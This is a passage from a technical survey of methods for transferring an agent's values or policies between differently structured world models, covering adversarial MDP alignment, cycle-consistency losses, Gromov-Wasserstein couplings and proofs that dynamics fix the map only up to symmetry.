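Kim and colleagues introduced generative adversarial MDP alignment, also in 2020. It uses demonstrations of tasks instead of random movement, and its theory explicitly allows several maps to fit.

Call a state-action pair *optimal* for a task if some optimal policy reaches that state and takes that action there. A *reduction* from the new model to the old one is then a state map φ and an action map ψ that meet three conditions:

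- If (φ(s), ψ(a)) is optimal in the old model, (s, a) is optimal in the new one.
- The maps reach every state and action that occurs in an optimal pair of the old model.
- The two dynamics agree wherever the translated pair is optimal.

This requires less than an exact map does, because the dynamics have to agree only along good behaviour, but it adds the requirement that good behaviour in the old model translates into good behaviour in the new one. Two models are *alignable* if a reduction exists in either direction. If the same reduction works for several tasks, the pairs of models for those tasks are *jointly alignable*.

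Adding tasks can rule out wrong maps. Suppose we have demonstrations of walking to the nearest end in an old corridor and a new one. The true map and the reflected map are both reductions, since reflecting a walk to the nearest end gives another walk to the nearest end. Now add demonstrations of walking to the right-hand end. Only the true map fits both tasks, because the reflected map would wrongly make walking left optimal in the new corridor. In general, the maps that fit all the tasks are the intersection of the sets of maps that fit each task. Kim and colleagues compare this to adding training data, which leaves fewer models that fit the data but fail on new cases.

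Such demonstrations are a demanding requirement for value transfer, because someone must already know how to do well at a few tasks in the new model and which old task each one corresponds to.

To train the maps, the method builds a combined policy π̂ for the new environment. It translates the new state with φ, asks the old expert for an action, and translates that action with a map g from old actions to new ones. The training minimises

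−J(π̂) + λ·d(σ̂, σ),

where J is how well the combined policy performs, σ is the distribution of steps that the old expert takes, σ̂ is the distribution of the combined policy's steps once translated into the old model, and d is a distance between them. In practice, imitation of the new environment's demonstrations takes the place of J, and a discriminator for each task takes the place of d. Each discriminator sees a state, an action and the next state together, so a map that shuffles moments in time gives itself away.

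Kim and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if a reduction exists, some φ and g make the combined policy optimal and the two distributions equal. Conversely, if φ and a one-to-one g achieve both for an old expert that uses every optimal action, then φ is the state map of a reduction. They call this a guarantee of "identifiability", but it guarantees only that every solution is *some* valid reduction. If there are two valid reductions, either satisfies the theorem, and U∘φ may differ between them.

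The theorem's assumptions are also much stronger than they look. The models must be deterministic, and under every policy the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Read literally, these assumptions exclude every model in which actions make a difference. A fixed policy with one action per state would have to run through all the states in a single loop. If any state offered a choice of next state, changing the policy's action there would leave no state leading to the old next state. The corridor is excluded, for example, because an agent that always moves right never returns to cell 1. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions weak, since physics is largely deterministic and walking is a repeating cycle, but the theorem is better taken as a motivation for the training objective than as a guarantee about real robots.

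### A pendulum and its mirror image

The experiments are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues measured the average distance between the learned state map's output and the true answer, over five random seeds:

| Pair of models | Generative adversarial MDP alignment | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and pendulum | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and cart with a pole | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| Two-link arm from two viewpoints | 0.092 | 5.12 |

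Several competing methods first pair the demonstrations in time, which fails when one is up to twice as long as the other or starts somewhere else. The method also gave sensible matches between bodies with no perfect reduction. For a four-link and a three-link snake, it matched two neighbouring joints of the longer snake to the joints of the shorter one and kept the rhythm of the wiggle.

The pendulum result is puzzling, though. A pendulum's state is its angle w and angular speed ẇ, and its action is a torque. Reversing the signs of all three leaves the equations of motion unchanged, and it also leaves the goal of balancing upright unchanged. The mirrored map should therefore be as valid a reduction as the true one, yet the reported map matched the true one closely.

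Kim and colleagues do not discuss the mirror symmetry, and neither the paper nor its appendices show why training found the true map rather than the mirrored one. The demonstrations may have ruled out the mirrored map. An expert starting with the pendulum hanging straight down has to swing it to one side first, and if it usually swings to the same side, the mirrored map no longer fits the recorded behaviour. The networks' initialization could also have been responsible. The appendix mentions that the pendulum demonstrations cluster around the upright position, where a state and its mirror image nearly coincide, so a low average error is weaker evidence against a mirrored map than it would be if the demonstrations were spread around the circle.

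For the two-link arm, the goals used in the demonstrations could have settled the map. In one experiment the expert's view of the arm was turned by 180 degrees, so that the point (1, 1) in the robot's own coordinates was (−1, −1) in the expert's. If the arm pivots at the centre of a flat table, turning the whole scene leaves its dynamics unchanged, so the dynamics alone can't determine whether the view has turned. But the demonstrations showed both versions of the arm reaching for the same set of goals, and the robot was given the matching between them. The learned map was good enough for the robot to trace letters, a task outside the training set, with no further practice.

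How much a good score proves about the map depends on the task. A map that confused forwards with backwards would score badly on running forwards, but one that confused left with right could still score well on balancing a pole, because the mirrored policy balances equally well. Using that map to transfer a preference for leaning left would produce a preference for leaning right.

### Later methods

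Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan (2024), in *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency*, argued that dynamics cycle-consistency suffers from compounding errors. One can translate the last state of a recording directly, or translate the first state and then apply the forward model again and again. The longer the recording, the further apart the two answers drift. Their alternative uses an *inverse* model, I, which looks at two successive old states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. The loss is

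L_eff = E[D(I(φ(s), φ(s′)) ‖ ψ(s, a))],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. Both I and ψ output a probability distribution over actions, and the loss is small when the translated action is the one that would have produced the translated step. They apply the same losses in both directions, with translators for states and actions each way.

With 1,000 recordings of random movement from each robot, the transferred policies scored as follows:

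| Transfer | CycleGAN | Dynamics cycle-consistency | Effect cycle-consistency | Effect, without new-to-old action translator ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah to three legs | −66 | 1,362 | 1,981 | 1,427 |
| Swimmer to four links | 8 | 54 | 207 | 55 |
| Ant to five legs | 29 | 671 | 872 | 720 |
| Jaco arm to Kinova3 arm | 1.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| UR5e arm to Panda arm | 1.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

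The last column shows the scores without ψ, which translates new actions into old ones. Removing ψ eliminates L_eff as written above and leaves only its counterpart in the other direction. The scores then fall most of the way back to those of dynamics cycle-consistency, which suggests that the inverse model was not the main reason for the improvement. De Blanc's formula also has each model predict the other, and these results favour that choice. The amount of data may matter too, since Zhang and colleagues had reported 2,471 and 204 for their own method on similar versions of the first two transfers, apparently from many more recordings. On the two pairs of robot arms, all the methods did poorly compared with the original policies, which scored about 45.

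Using an inverse model instead of a forward model does not remove the ambiguity caused by symmetry. Reflecting the corridor turns a step from cell 2 to cell 3 into a step from cell 3 to cell 2. The inverse model correctly labels that step "left", which is what the swapped action map predicts, so the loss is 0.

For the running and swimming robots, Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan added the robot's position on the ground to its state, alongside its joint movements. They measured a map's error by checking whether this position stayed the same after translation, assuming that it should. This is reasonable for a robot that has only gained a leg, but it gives a map that turns or mirrors the ground plane a higher error than one that leaves the plane unchanged.

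Matching by dynamics alone has done poorly in more recent tests. In *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested effect cycle-consistency on two running tasks and two arm tasks. It gave steadier results than CMD, a 2023 extension of dynamics cycle-consistency, but did much worse than an ordinary algorithm that learned each task from scratch. CMD's final scores were −253 on HalfCheetah and 0.8 on wiping a table, while learning from scratch reached 10,986 and 47.6. These results show that a map learned this way can be less useful than no map, although the comparison favored the algorithm that learned from scratch, which could see the new task's rewards when the matching methods could not.

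Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing rewards and give a small example. In a three-by-three grid, a robot can take two routes of equal length to the exit, and only one passes a treasure. Mapping the best route in the new grid onto either route in the old one gives a cycle loss of 0. The example compares maps only along the routes, so mapping the whole grid, including obstacles, might still distinguish the two routes. Their method chooses the map partly by how well it explains the new environment's rewards, which an agent in an ontological crisis doesn't have.

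In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace the instability of unsupervised methods to the assumption that the two environments are isomorphic. They point out that even when this assumption holds, there may be many isomorphisms between the environments, possibly infinitely many. They add a few expert demonstrations from the new environment, only one in some tests.

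## Matching by internal distances: Gromov-Wasserstein alignment

The methods so far test a match one step at a time, by checking that stepping and translating give the same result in either order. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment considers all pairs of states at once. It measures the distance between every two states within each model, such as the time an agent needs to get from one to the other, and looks for the match that best preserves those distances. For a small model, this needs no neural network and no guess about which actions correspond. But the method uses the dynamics only through the distances, so the result depends heavily on what they leave out.

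### From optimal transport to Gromov-Wasserstein

Optimal transport finds the way to move a quantity from one arrangement to another with the least total work. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. For two models, the piles are weights μ₁(s) on the new states and μ₀(t) on the old ones, each adding up to 1. A *coupling* is a table of non-negative numbers Γ(s, t) giving how much of the weight on new state s goes to old state t. The entries for each state must add up to that state's weight. If moving one unit of weight from s to t takes work c(s, t), the best coupling minimises Σ c(s, t) Γ(s, t). This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

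The difficulty is the price list. Anyone who makes it cheap to move new cell 5 to old cell 4 has already decided that the two are alike, and an agent in an ontological crisis doesn't know that. In 2011 Facundo Mémoli introduced the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which needs only a distance d₁ between new states and a distance d₀ between old ones:

GW² = min over Γ of Σ |d₁(s, s′) − d₀(t, t′)|² Γ(s, t) Γ(s′, t′),

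summed over all s and s′ in the new model and all t and t′ in the old. To read the formula, imagine drawing two matched pairs independently from the table Γ. The first pairs new state s with old state t, and the second pairs s′ with t′. If the match is good, s and s′ are as far apart as t and t′. The sum is the average squared difference between those two distances, and "cost" below means this sum. No term compares a new state directly with an old one. According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the result is a true distance between weighted spaces, provided we count two spaces as the same when they differ only by a relabelling that preserves distances and weights.

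A coupling Γ also gives a probabilistic state map, φ(t | s) = Γ(s, t)/μ₁(s), which is the share of new state s that goes to old state t. Value transfer then works as before.

### Two perfect matches and the mixture between them

Take two copies of the four-cell corridor, with a weight of ¼ on each cell and |i − j| as the distance between cells i and j. Four couplings show how the cost behaves:

| Coupling | Cost | Transferred utilities, new cells 1 to 4 |
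|---|---|---|
| Identity (each cell to the same number) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Reflection (1 with 4, 2 with 3) | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Half identity, half reflection | 1.5 | ½, 0, 0, ½ |
| Uniform (every cell spread over all four) | 1.875 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

The identity and the reflection preserve every distance, so the average squared difference between old and new distances is 0 for each. For the mixture, both draws come from the same match half the time, and the difference is 0. Otherwise one draw comes from the identity and the other from the reflection, and the squared differences average 3, so the overall average is 1.5. The largest differences involve the end cells. For example, new cell 1 may go to old cell 1 in one draw and to old cell 4 in the other, which compares a distance of 0 with a distance of 3 and contributes 9. Under the uniform coupling the two distances are independent, so the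 average squared difference is twice the variance of the distance between two random cells, or 2 × 0.9375 = 1.875.

The mixture arguably represents the ambiguity correctly, since the distances give no reason to prefer the identity to the reflection, but its cost is almost as high as that of a coupling with no information about the match. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026) prove a general result in *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality*. If no two states of a model have identical distances to all the others, and the minimum cost is 0, then every optimal coupling is a single one-to-one match that preserves distances, rather than a mixture.

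When the Gromov-Wasserstein objective is zero, the distance between two states in one model must equal the distance between their partners in the other. If s were matched partly to t and partly to t*, then the distances from t and t* to any other old state would both equal the distance from s to that state's partner. So t and t* would have the same distances to every other old state, which the assumption rules out.

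Rioux and colleagues also show that the perfect match is unique exactly when the only relabelling that preserves the model's distances and weights is the one that leaves everything in place. An optimiser that reaches cost 0 returns one exact match, and its output doesn't show whether there are others. In the corridor, it would report a perfect fit and send the agent to one end. The agent would have to search separately to discover the tie.

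The weights also affect the answer. They usually record how often the agent visits each state, and an agent that moves left and right at random visits all the cells of a corridor equally often. Each of the five new cells then has weight ⅕ and each of the four old cells has weight ¼, so no coupling can match the two right-hand end cells only to each other. A coupling that fills the old cells from left to right sends a quarter of new cell 4 to old cell 4, and the transferred utilities are (0, 0, 0, ¼, 1). If the old weights were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the same procedure would give nearly the map that de Blanc found, with utilities of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Both couplings have a Gromov-Wasserstein objective of 0.5. The utility of new cell 4 therefore depends on how often the agent used to visit each old cell.

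### Searching for the best coupling

Ordinary transport is easy partly because its cost is linear in Γ. In the Gromov-Wasserstein formula Γ appears twice, which makes the problem quadratic and in general *non-convex*. For a convex function, the value at a mixture of two points is never higher than the same mixture of their values. In the corridor, the identity and the reflection both have cost 0, but a mixture with share w on the reflection and the rest on the identity has cost 6w(1 − w), which reaches 1.5 at w = 1/2. A method that only moves to lower costs ends up at whichever minimum it started nearest, and larger models also have local minima whose cost is above the lowest possible.

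One common method, *conditional gradient*, turns the hard problem into a series of easy ones. It starts from some coupling Γ and uses it to compute a price for every pair,

c(s, t) = Σ |d₁(s, s′) − d₀(t, t′)|² Γ(s′, t′),

which is how badly s and t would fit together if everything else stayed matched as it is now. It then solves the ordinary transport problem with those prices, moves Γ towards the solution as far as this lowers the cost, and repeats.

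With the uniform coupling as the starting point, the penalty in the corridor is 2.5 for matching an end cell with an end cell, 2 for an end cell with a middle cell, and 1 for a middle cell with a middle cell. Matching ends with ends and middles with middles gives the lowest total penalty, 1.75. Four one-to-one plans tie at this total: the identity, the reflection, one that swaps only the ends, and one that swaps only the middles. The software returns one of them based on details unrelated to the corridor, such as the order in which it lists the cells.

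If it returns the identity or the reflection, the next move reduces the distortion to 0. If it returns the plan that swaps only the middles, the distortion falls to 0.5 and the method can get stuck. When the distortion of each possible match is recomputed from this plan, every match has a distortion of at least ½ per unit moved. The current plan already achieves this minimum, so the usual stopping test passes. Yet mixing in a share w of the identity would lower the total distortion to 0.5 − 0.5w². This improvement has no first-order term in w, so the test doesn't detect it.

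The usual precaution is to run the search from many random couplings and keep the result with the lowest objective value, much as de Blanc did with ten runs. This guards against stopping at 0.5, but the starting points still determine whether the search returns the identity or the reflection. Related methods also depend on where they start. *On the Wasserstein alignment problem* (2025) studies a broader problem that includes a version of Gromov-Wasserstein, and notes that iterative closest point, a standard local search for aligning shapes, often ends in a local minimum when the initial alignment is poor.

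Many implementations spread the coupling Γ out by minimising the cost minus ε times the entropy −Σ Γ log Γ, where ε controls the amount of smoothing. This makes each transport problem faster to solve and gives it a unique solution. Rioux and colleagues rewrite the whole smoothed problem as a family of ordinary transport problems, with an outer search over two auxiliary vectors, and obtain algorithms with convergence guarantees, though these don't extend to the unsmoothed problem.

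Rioux and colleagues show that with enough smoothing (a large enough ε), the best coupling is unique. In the corridor, a unique solution can't favour one end, because its reflection would be a second, equally good solution. New cells 1 and 4 must therefore get the same utility. Even with a small ε, a smoothed search that starts from the uniform coupling should stay balanced in exact arithmetic, because each step has a single, symmetric solution. It would settle near the half-and-half mixture, on top of the hill. A smoothing setting chosen for speed could thus lead two programs to give an agent quite different values from the same pair of models, with one sending it to a particular wall and the other leaving it indifferent between the two.

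### Turning transitions into distances

Gromov-Wasserstein needs distances between states, but an MDP provides transition probabilities. The simplest way to convert these into distances is to use the travel time between states. In the corridor, the fewest moves from cell i to cell j is |i − j|, the distance used above.

If transitions are uncertain, or the agent follows a fixed policy, one can use the expected number of steps instead. An agent moving at random in the corridor takes 2 steps on average to get from cell 1 to cell 2, but 6 to get back, because it can wander off to the right. The average of the two directions is 4, and for any pair of cells it is exactly 4|i − j|, so here a random walk and a purposeful one give the same geometry.

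Travel times don't record whether a journey is reliable. A move that works half the time and a route of two certain steps both take 2 steps on average. If one state can't be reached from another, the time is infinite and the formula fails, so the user has to cap it or discount distant arrivals. Travel times also omit the names of the moves, which were enough for de Blanc's score to rule out the reflection. But dividing each model's distances by their average corrects for a difference in the length of their time steps, which de Blanc's method couldn't do.

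Matching by internal distances can easily lose the direction of transitions if the distances are made symmetric. Suppose a model has three states and only one action, which leads from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Going from A to B takes 1 step, and going from B to A takes 2. Averaging the two directions puts every pair of states 1.5 steps apart, as in an equilateral triangle, so all six ways of matching the model to a copy of itself match these averaged distances exactly. Only three of them, the rotations, preserve the dynamics, because the other three reverse the cycle.

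Averaging d(A, B) and d(B, A) is unnecessary, because the formula also works when they differ. *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) cites a 2019 proof by Chowdhury and Mémoli that the result is still a distance, with a looser rule for when two spaces count as the same. With the directed times of 1 and 2, the formula gives 0 for the three rotations and ⅔ for the three reversals.

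Two other conversions compare the futures that follow from each state. The *diffusion distance* between two states measures how differently random walkers starting from them are distributed over the states after k steps. The *successor representation* lists, for each starting state, the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits discounted. The distance between two states is the straight-line distance between their lists. With random moves and a discount factor of 0.9, this distance is 1.56 or 1.69 for neighbouring cells of the corridor, 2.74 for cells two steps apart, and 3.61 for the two ends.

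| Distance | Perfect matches, corridor | Perfect matches, one-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, directed | 2 | 3 |
| Travel time, averaged over both directions | 2 | 6 |
| Diffusion distance | 8 | 6 |
| Successor-representation distance | 2 | 6 |
| *Allowed by the dynamics* | *2* | *3* |

The diffusion distance does surprisingly badly on the corridor. After one random step, a walker from cell 2 is in cell 1 or 3, and a walker from cell 3 is in cell 2 or 4. Those outcomes don't overlap, so the diffusion distance puts the two middle cells as far apart as the two ends. Every other pair shares one outcome, so the four cells form the corners of a square, which has eight symmetries. Taking more steps shrinks the square but doesn't change its shape. One of the eight perfect matches sends new cell 3 to old cell 4, so an agent trying to reach the right-hand wall would stop one step short.

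Under both of these distances, the one-way cycle is also an equilateral triangle, because comparing two states' lists of future states gives the same result in either order. The expected number of visits to B starting from A does differ from the expected number to A starting from B, and one could put those numbers into the formula directly. A zero cost means that the match preserves whatever the user chose to measure, but the match may not commute with the dynamics, so the agent should check that by stepping through both models.

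### Imitating an expert with a different body

The best-known use of Gromov-Wasserstein in reinforcement learning transfers behaviour rather than values. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to learn from one demonstration by an expert with a different body, without a reward or any demonstration in its own body. Kim and colleagues had needed demonstrations of several tasks in both bodies to learn their maps.

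The method compares the state-action pairs that the expert visits with those that the learner visits, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. Let e be an expert pair, z a learner pair, ρ(z) the learner's weight on z, and Γ* the best coupling. The learner receives a *pseudo-reward*

r(z) = −(1/ρ(z)) Σ |d_E(e, e′) − d_A(z, z′)|² Γ*(e, z) Γ*(e′, z′),

summed over e, e′ and z′, where d_E and d_A are the distances in the expert's and the learner's spaces. Each pair is thus charged for its own share of the mismatch. Averaged over everything the learner does, the pseudo-reward equals minus the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, so a learner that earns more of it has moved closer to the expert's pattern of distances. In practice the learner runs one episode, computes the coupling by conditional gradient, assigns the pseudo-rewards, updates its policy with a standard algorithm, and repeats. The coupling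 changes with every episode, so the target keeps moving, but in tests with five random seeds the learners' totals rose quickly and then levelled off.

Theorem 1 in the paper says when this should work. It assumes one-to-one maps φ from the expert's states to the learner's and ψ from the expert's actions to the learner's, which preserve distances and satisfy three conditions:

- The reward for s and a equals the reward for φ(s) and ψ(a).
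- The probability of moving from s to s′ under a equals that of moving from φ(s) to φ(s′) under ψ(a).
- The probability of starting in s equals that of starting in φ(s).

If the expert's policy is optimal, any learner policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to it is *isometric* to an optimal policy for the learner. Two policies are isometric if some one-to-one match between the state-action pairs they visit preserves all the distances.

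The condition on rewards matters most for value transfer. For a robot, it concerns two tasks whose rewards are set before the matching begins. In value transfer, the map supplies the new rewards, so any map the agent picks satisfies the condition, even a bad one. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a policy can be isometric to an optimal one without being optimal.

Fickinger and colleagues first tested the method on a maze and its mirror image, where the theorem applies. The learner found an optimal route through the mirrored maze from one demonstration in the original. They argue from the maze's shape that every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal there, so the theorem's weak conclusion was enough in this case.

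The theorem did not cover the second test. The expert swung up a pendulum, whose state has three numbers, and the learner controlled a cart with a pole, whose state has five. The learner also learned to swing its pole up. The paper shows frames of the learned behaviour for both results but gives no success rates. In a third test, the learner's direction of movement depended on the random seed. An appendix adds a sparse reward for reaching the end of the maze. A standard algorithm could not learn from that reward alone, but the method combined with it did about as well as a learner given a demonstration from its own maze.

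We can learn little from these results about matching transition structures, because the distances don't come from transitions. They are Euclidean (straight-line) distances between lists of positions, angles, speeds and actions. Two points on opposite sides of a thin maze wall are therefore close, even if the walk between them is long. Euclidean distance also depends on units, and Zhu and colleagues warn in their survey that one badly scaled quantity can dominate the cost.

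The method also ignores the order of events, as Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that, in a corridor, the expert moves right from cells 1, 2 and 3, and the learner moves left from cells 4, 3 and 2. The two sets of state-action pairs have the same internal distances, so the cost is 0. One zero-cost coupling matches the expert's first step with the learner's first, and another matches it with the learner's last, so the cost does not distinguish imitating a walk from running it backwards.

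For ordinary transport, the survey describes TemporalOT, which lets two moments match only if they occur at nearly the same time in their recordings. This limit would exclude the backwards coupling in a long enough walk, but it requires assuming that the two recordings start together and run at similar speeds. The survey also lists the option of supplying a few known pairs.

### Transport that follows the dynamics

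Another line of work builds the order of events into the transport problem. In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) compare two Markov chains, each obtained from an MDP by fixing the agent's policy. They couple whole histories, allowing each chain's next state to depend on the past of both chains but not on the future of either. They look for the coupling that minimises the expected total of c(xₜ, yₜ), where xₜ and yₜ are the two chains' states at time t and later steps count for less. Their algorithm estimates this minimum from observed transitions, without knowing the transition probabilities.

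One experiment closely resembles the corridor with a lamp. The first chain is a random walk over ten positions. The second has fifty states, each combining a position with an irrelevant label from 1 to 5 that changes at random. With up to 100,000 samples, the algorithm recovered a clear block structure that grouped the fifty states by position, although it had treated the states as unrelated.

This comes much closer to recovering an ontology from its dynamics than Euclidean matching does, but it still needs a penalty c for matching a state of one chain with a state of the other. Calo and colleagues used deliberately uninformative penalties, which clearly distinguished only the first position from the last and treated all the others alike. De Blanc's agent got exactly this information from its sensor, which registered left end, right end or neither. If the penalties had not distinguished the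 ends, the reflected match would have done equally well unless the chains' starting states distinguished them. Each update also involves a table with 10² × 50², or 250,000, entries, so Calo and colleagues regard larger state spaces as the main open problem.

Earlier distances of this kind have the same requirement, with one exception. *Alignment and Comparison of Directed Networks via Transition Couplings of Random Walks* (2021) preserves the direction of links but starts from a cost between the two sets of nodes, as do the distances in *Distances for Markov Chains, and Their Differentiation* (2023). *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* (2022) uses only distances within each chain. It defines a Gromov-Wasserstein distance for Markov chains by also coupling where each chain goes over the next k steps. Of these definitions, it is the closest to what an agent with only two transition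 structures would need.

Shokri's proposal *TERRA* (2026) shows that any correspondence between two domains has a mismatch of at least half a Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy between their transitions and rewards. The proposal has not been tested experimentally.

### Carrying preferences instead of policies

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Gromov-Wasserstein couplings to transfer human preferences between robot tasks, which is much closer to transferring values. For each of a few source tasks, people compared 100 pairs of short clips of a robot at work and said which clip they preferred. The system then had to learn a new task, sometimes with a different robot arm, without any comparisons for that task.

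It represents each comparison by the difference between its two clips and computes a coupling between the labelled comparisons from the old tasks and unlabelled ones from the new task. If Γ(i, j) is the weight between old comparison i and new comparison j, and Y(i) is 1 when people preferred the first clip, the estimated preference for the new comparison is

Σᵢ Γ(i, j) Y(i) / Σᵢ Γ(i, j).

This applies value transfer with a probabilistic map to comparisons instead of states. The system labels each comparison with the answer that has the most support, and assigns that label lower confidence when the votes are divided.

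An earlier method, PEARL, computed its couplings from raw states and actions. When the robot's body changed, the accuracy of PEARL's labels, judged by each task's true reward, fell to a small fraction of its former level. Wang and colleagues instead measured distances in a learned space. Their labels kept most of their accuracy after a change of body, and the robots' performance on the new tasks fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

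The comparison between the two methods suggests that the choice of distance matters more than the transport method. However, the learned distances depend little on the dynamics. The same human answers helped train the space, partly to separate preferred clips from rejected ones, and both robots' clips pass through shared layers of one network. Distances alone would also not determine the direction of preference. If the two clips in each comparison appear in random order, the collection of differences looks much the same when every difference changes sign. A coupling that matched each comparison with its opposite would therefore preserve most of the distances while reversing the preferences. The labels were highly accurate, so this rarely happened, and something other than the distances must have determined the direction.

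## The view that dynamics fix the map only up to symmetry

When two models match exactly, their transition structures determine the map between them only up to a symmetry, whichever algorithm does the matching. Without labels, the map that reflects the corridor ties with the true map under de Blanc's score, dynamics cycle-consistency and Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, and no other method would do better. Researchers have proved versions of this limit for images, colours and learned models of the world. The proof for states and actions takes only a few lines.

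### Why every exact map is one map followed by a symmetry

Suppose the state map φ and action map ψ form a one-to-one exact map from the new model to the old, so that

φ(T₁(s, a)) = T₀(φ(s), ψ(a)).

A symmetry of the old model relabels its states by σ and its actions by τ without changing its transitions:

σ(T₀(t, b)) = T₀(σ(t), τ(b)).

Following φ with a symmetry gives another exact map. To see this, apply σ to both sides of the first equation and then use the second:

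σ(φ(T₁(s, a))) = σ(T₀(φ(s), ψ(a))) = T₀(σ(φ(s)), τ(ψ(a))).

So σ∘φ, paired with τ∘ψ, commutes with the dynamics just as φ does.

There are no other one-to-one exact maps. Let φ′ and ψ′ be any rival pair. Define σ = φ′∘φ⁻¹, which takes an old state back to its partner under φ and then forward again under φ′, and define τ = ψ′∘ψ⁻¹ in the same way. (Here φ⁻¹ is a true inverse, unlike de Blanc's.) For any old state t and old action b, let s and a be their partners in the new model, so that φ(s) = t and ψ(a) = b. Then

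σ(T₀(t, b)) = σ(φ(T₁(s, a))) = φ′(T₁(s, a)) = T₀(φ′(s), ψ′(a)) = T₀(σ(t), τ(b)).

The first and last expressions in this chain are equal, which is what it means for σ to be a symmetry, and φ′ = σ∘φ by construction. If transitions are uncertain, the same argument works with probabilities in place of single outcomes.

The map φ gives new state s the utility U(φ(s)), and the rival map gives it U(σ(φ(s))). Since φ reaches every old state, the two agree everywhere exactly when U(σ(t)) = U(t) for every old state t. All the exact maps therefore transfer the same values if and only if U is constant on orbits. For the corridor, this means U(1) = U(4) and U(2) = U(3). The goal of standing at either end meets this condition, but the goal of standing at the right end does not.

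Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give the same condition for statistical models with hidden variables. They call anything computed from the fitted model a task, so value transfer is a task. They ask when unlimited data would determine a task's result. It would if the result is the same everywhere on each orbit, even if the hidden variables remain undetermined.

When the models match only roughly, every map, good or bad, still has the same score as its symmetric copies, but the other half of the theorem, that those copies are the only alternatives, is no longer guaranteed. In de Blanc's score, the old model's prediction for move x is the product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ. Let σ be written as a matrix and let y be the move that τ pairs with x, so that σT₀ˣ = T₀ʸσ. Replacing φ by σφ, φ⁻¹ by φ⁻¹σ⁻¹ and x by y gives φ⁻¹σ⁻¹T₀ʸσφ, which equals the original product. In the comparisons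 that run the other way, only the order of the rows and columns changes, so the score stays the same.

### The wrong wall and the wrong corner

There are two exact maps between two copies of the four-cell corridor if it has no end sensor and the moves have no names. A search that starts from random numbers favours neither, so half the time it returns the reflected map, which sends the agent to the left wall.

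A larger symmetry group makes the odds worse. Suppose an agent in an empty square grid can move north, south, east or west, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. The grid has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one that changes nothing) and four reflections, each with a matching permutation of the moves. Suppose also that the old utility function is 1 in the north-east corner and 0 elsewhere. Exactly two of the eight symmetries send the north-east corner to any given corner, so a randomly chosen exact map matches that corner correctly with probability 2/8, or ¼.

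In general the probability is 1 divided by the size of the prized state's orbit. For a five-by-five grid this gives:

| Prized cell | Size of its orbit | Chance that a random exact map finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The centre | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the 16 other cells on a diagonal or on the middle row or column | 4 | ¼ |
| Any of the 8 remaining cells, all on the edge | 8 | ⅛ |

If the designer was equally likely to prize any cell, the average chance is the number of orbits divided by the number of cells, or 6/25.

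The agent does not need the true map to get the values right. Two maps place the corner correctly, the true one and one that reflects the grid about the diagonal through that corner. The reflection mislabels 20 of the 25 cells, but all 20 have a utility of 0 before and after. It would matter only if the agent later acquired a preference between, say, the north-west and south-east corners.

### Two carts and a lamp

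The theorem covers only one-to-one maps. If the new model is richer than the old one, the map has to merge states, and then several maps can fit the dynamics perfectly even if no symmetry connects them.

Suppose the old model describes a cart in a four-cell corridor, with a third move, "stay", that does nothing. The agent then learns that it controls two carts, each in its own four-cell corridor. Each of the four moves pushes one cart left or right while the other stands still. The second corridor also has a lamp, which switches on or off whenever the agent pushes that corridor's cart right from the last cell. A state of the new model consists of both carts' cells and whether the lamp is on, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states.

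One exact map gives the first cart's cell and ignores everything else. It pairs the first cart's moves with "left" and "right", and both of the second cart's moves with "stay". Another exact map gives the second cart's cell, and pairs that cart's moves with "left" and "right" and both of the first cart's moves with "stay". The lamp does not affect this map, because pushing right from the last cell switches the lamp but leaves the cart in cell 4, as the old model predicts. Both maps need the "stay" move, because without it the old model would have no move to match a push on the other cart.

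No symmetry of the new model exchanges the two carts. The second cart and its lamp have eight combined states, which form a single line. The line runs from cell 1 to cell 4 with the lamp off, then, after the switch, back from cell 4 to cell 1 with the lamp on. The first cart has only four positions, so the new model is a four-by-eight grid. A symmetry can reverse either side of this grid, but it can't swap the two sides because their lengths differ.

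Each of the two maps also has a reflected version, because the old corridor is symmetric under reflection. That makes four exact maps, and there are no others if each move must always correspond to the same move in the other model. Depending on the map, the goal "right end" becomes the first cart at the right, the first cart at the left, the second at the right or the second at the left. Each map merges eight new states into every old cell, so preferring maps that merge fewer states would not settle which one to use.

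Being constant on orbits is no longer enough for a utility function to transfer unambiguously here. The goal "either end" treats cells 1 and 4 alike, but it still matters which cart should be there. Under one map, the transferred utility is U of the first cart's cell, and under another it is U of the second cart's cell. These agree in all 32 states only if U is the same in every cell. When the new model contains more than the old one, the number of symmetries is therefore only a lower limit on the ambiguity.

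### More data and more search

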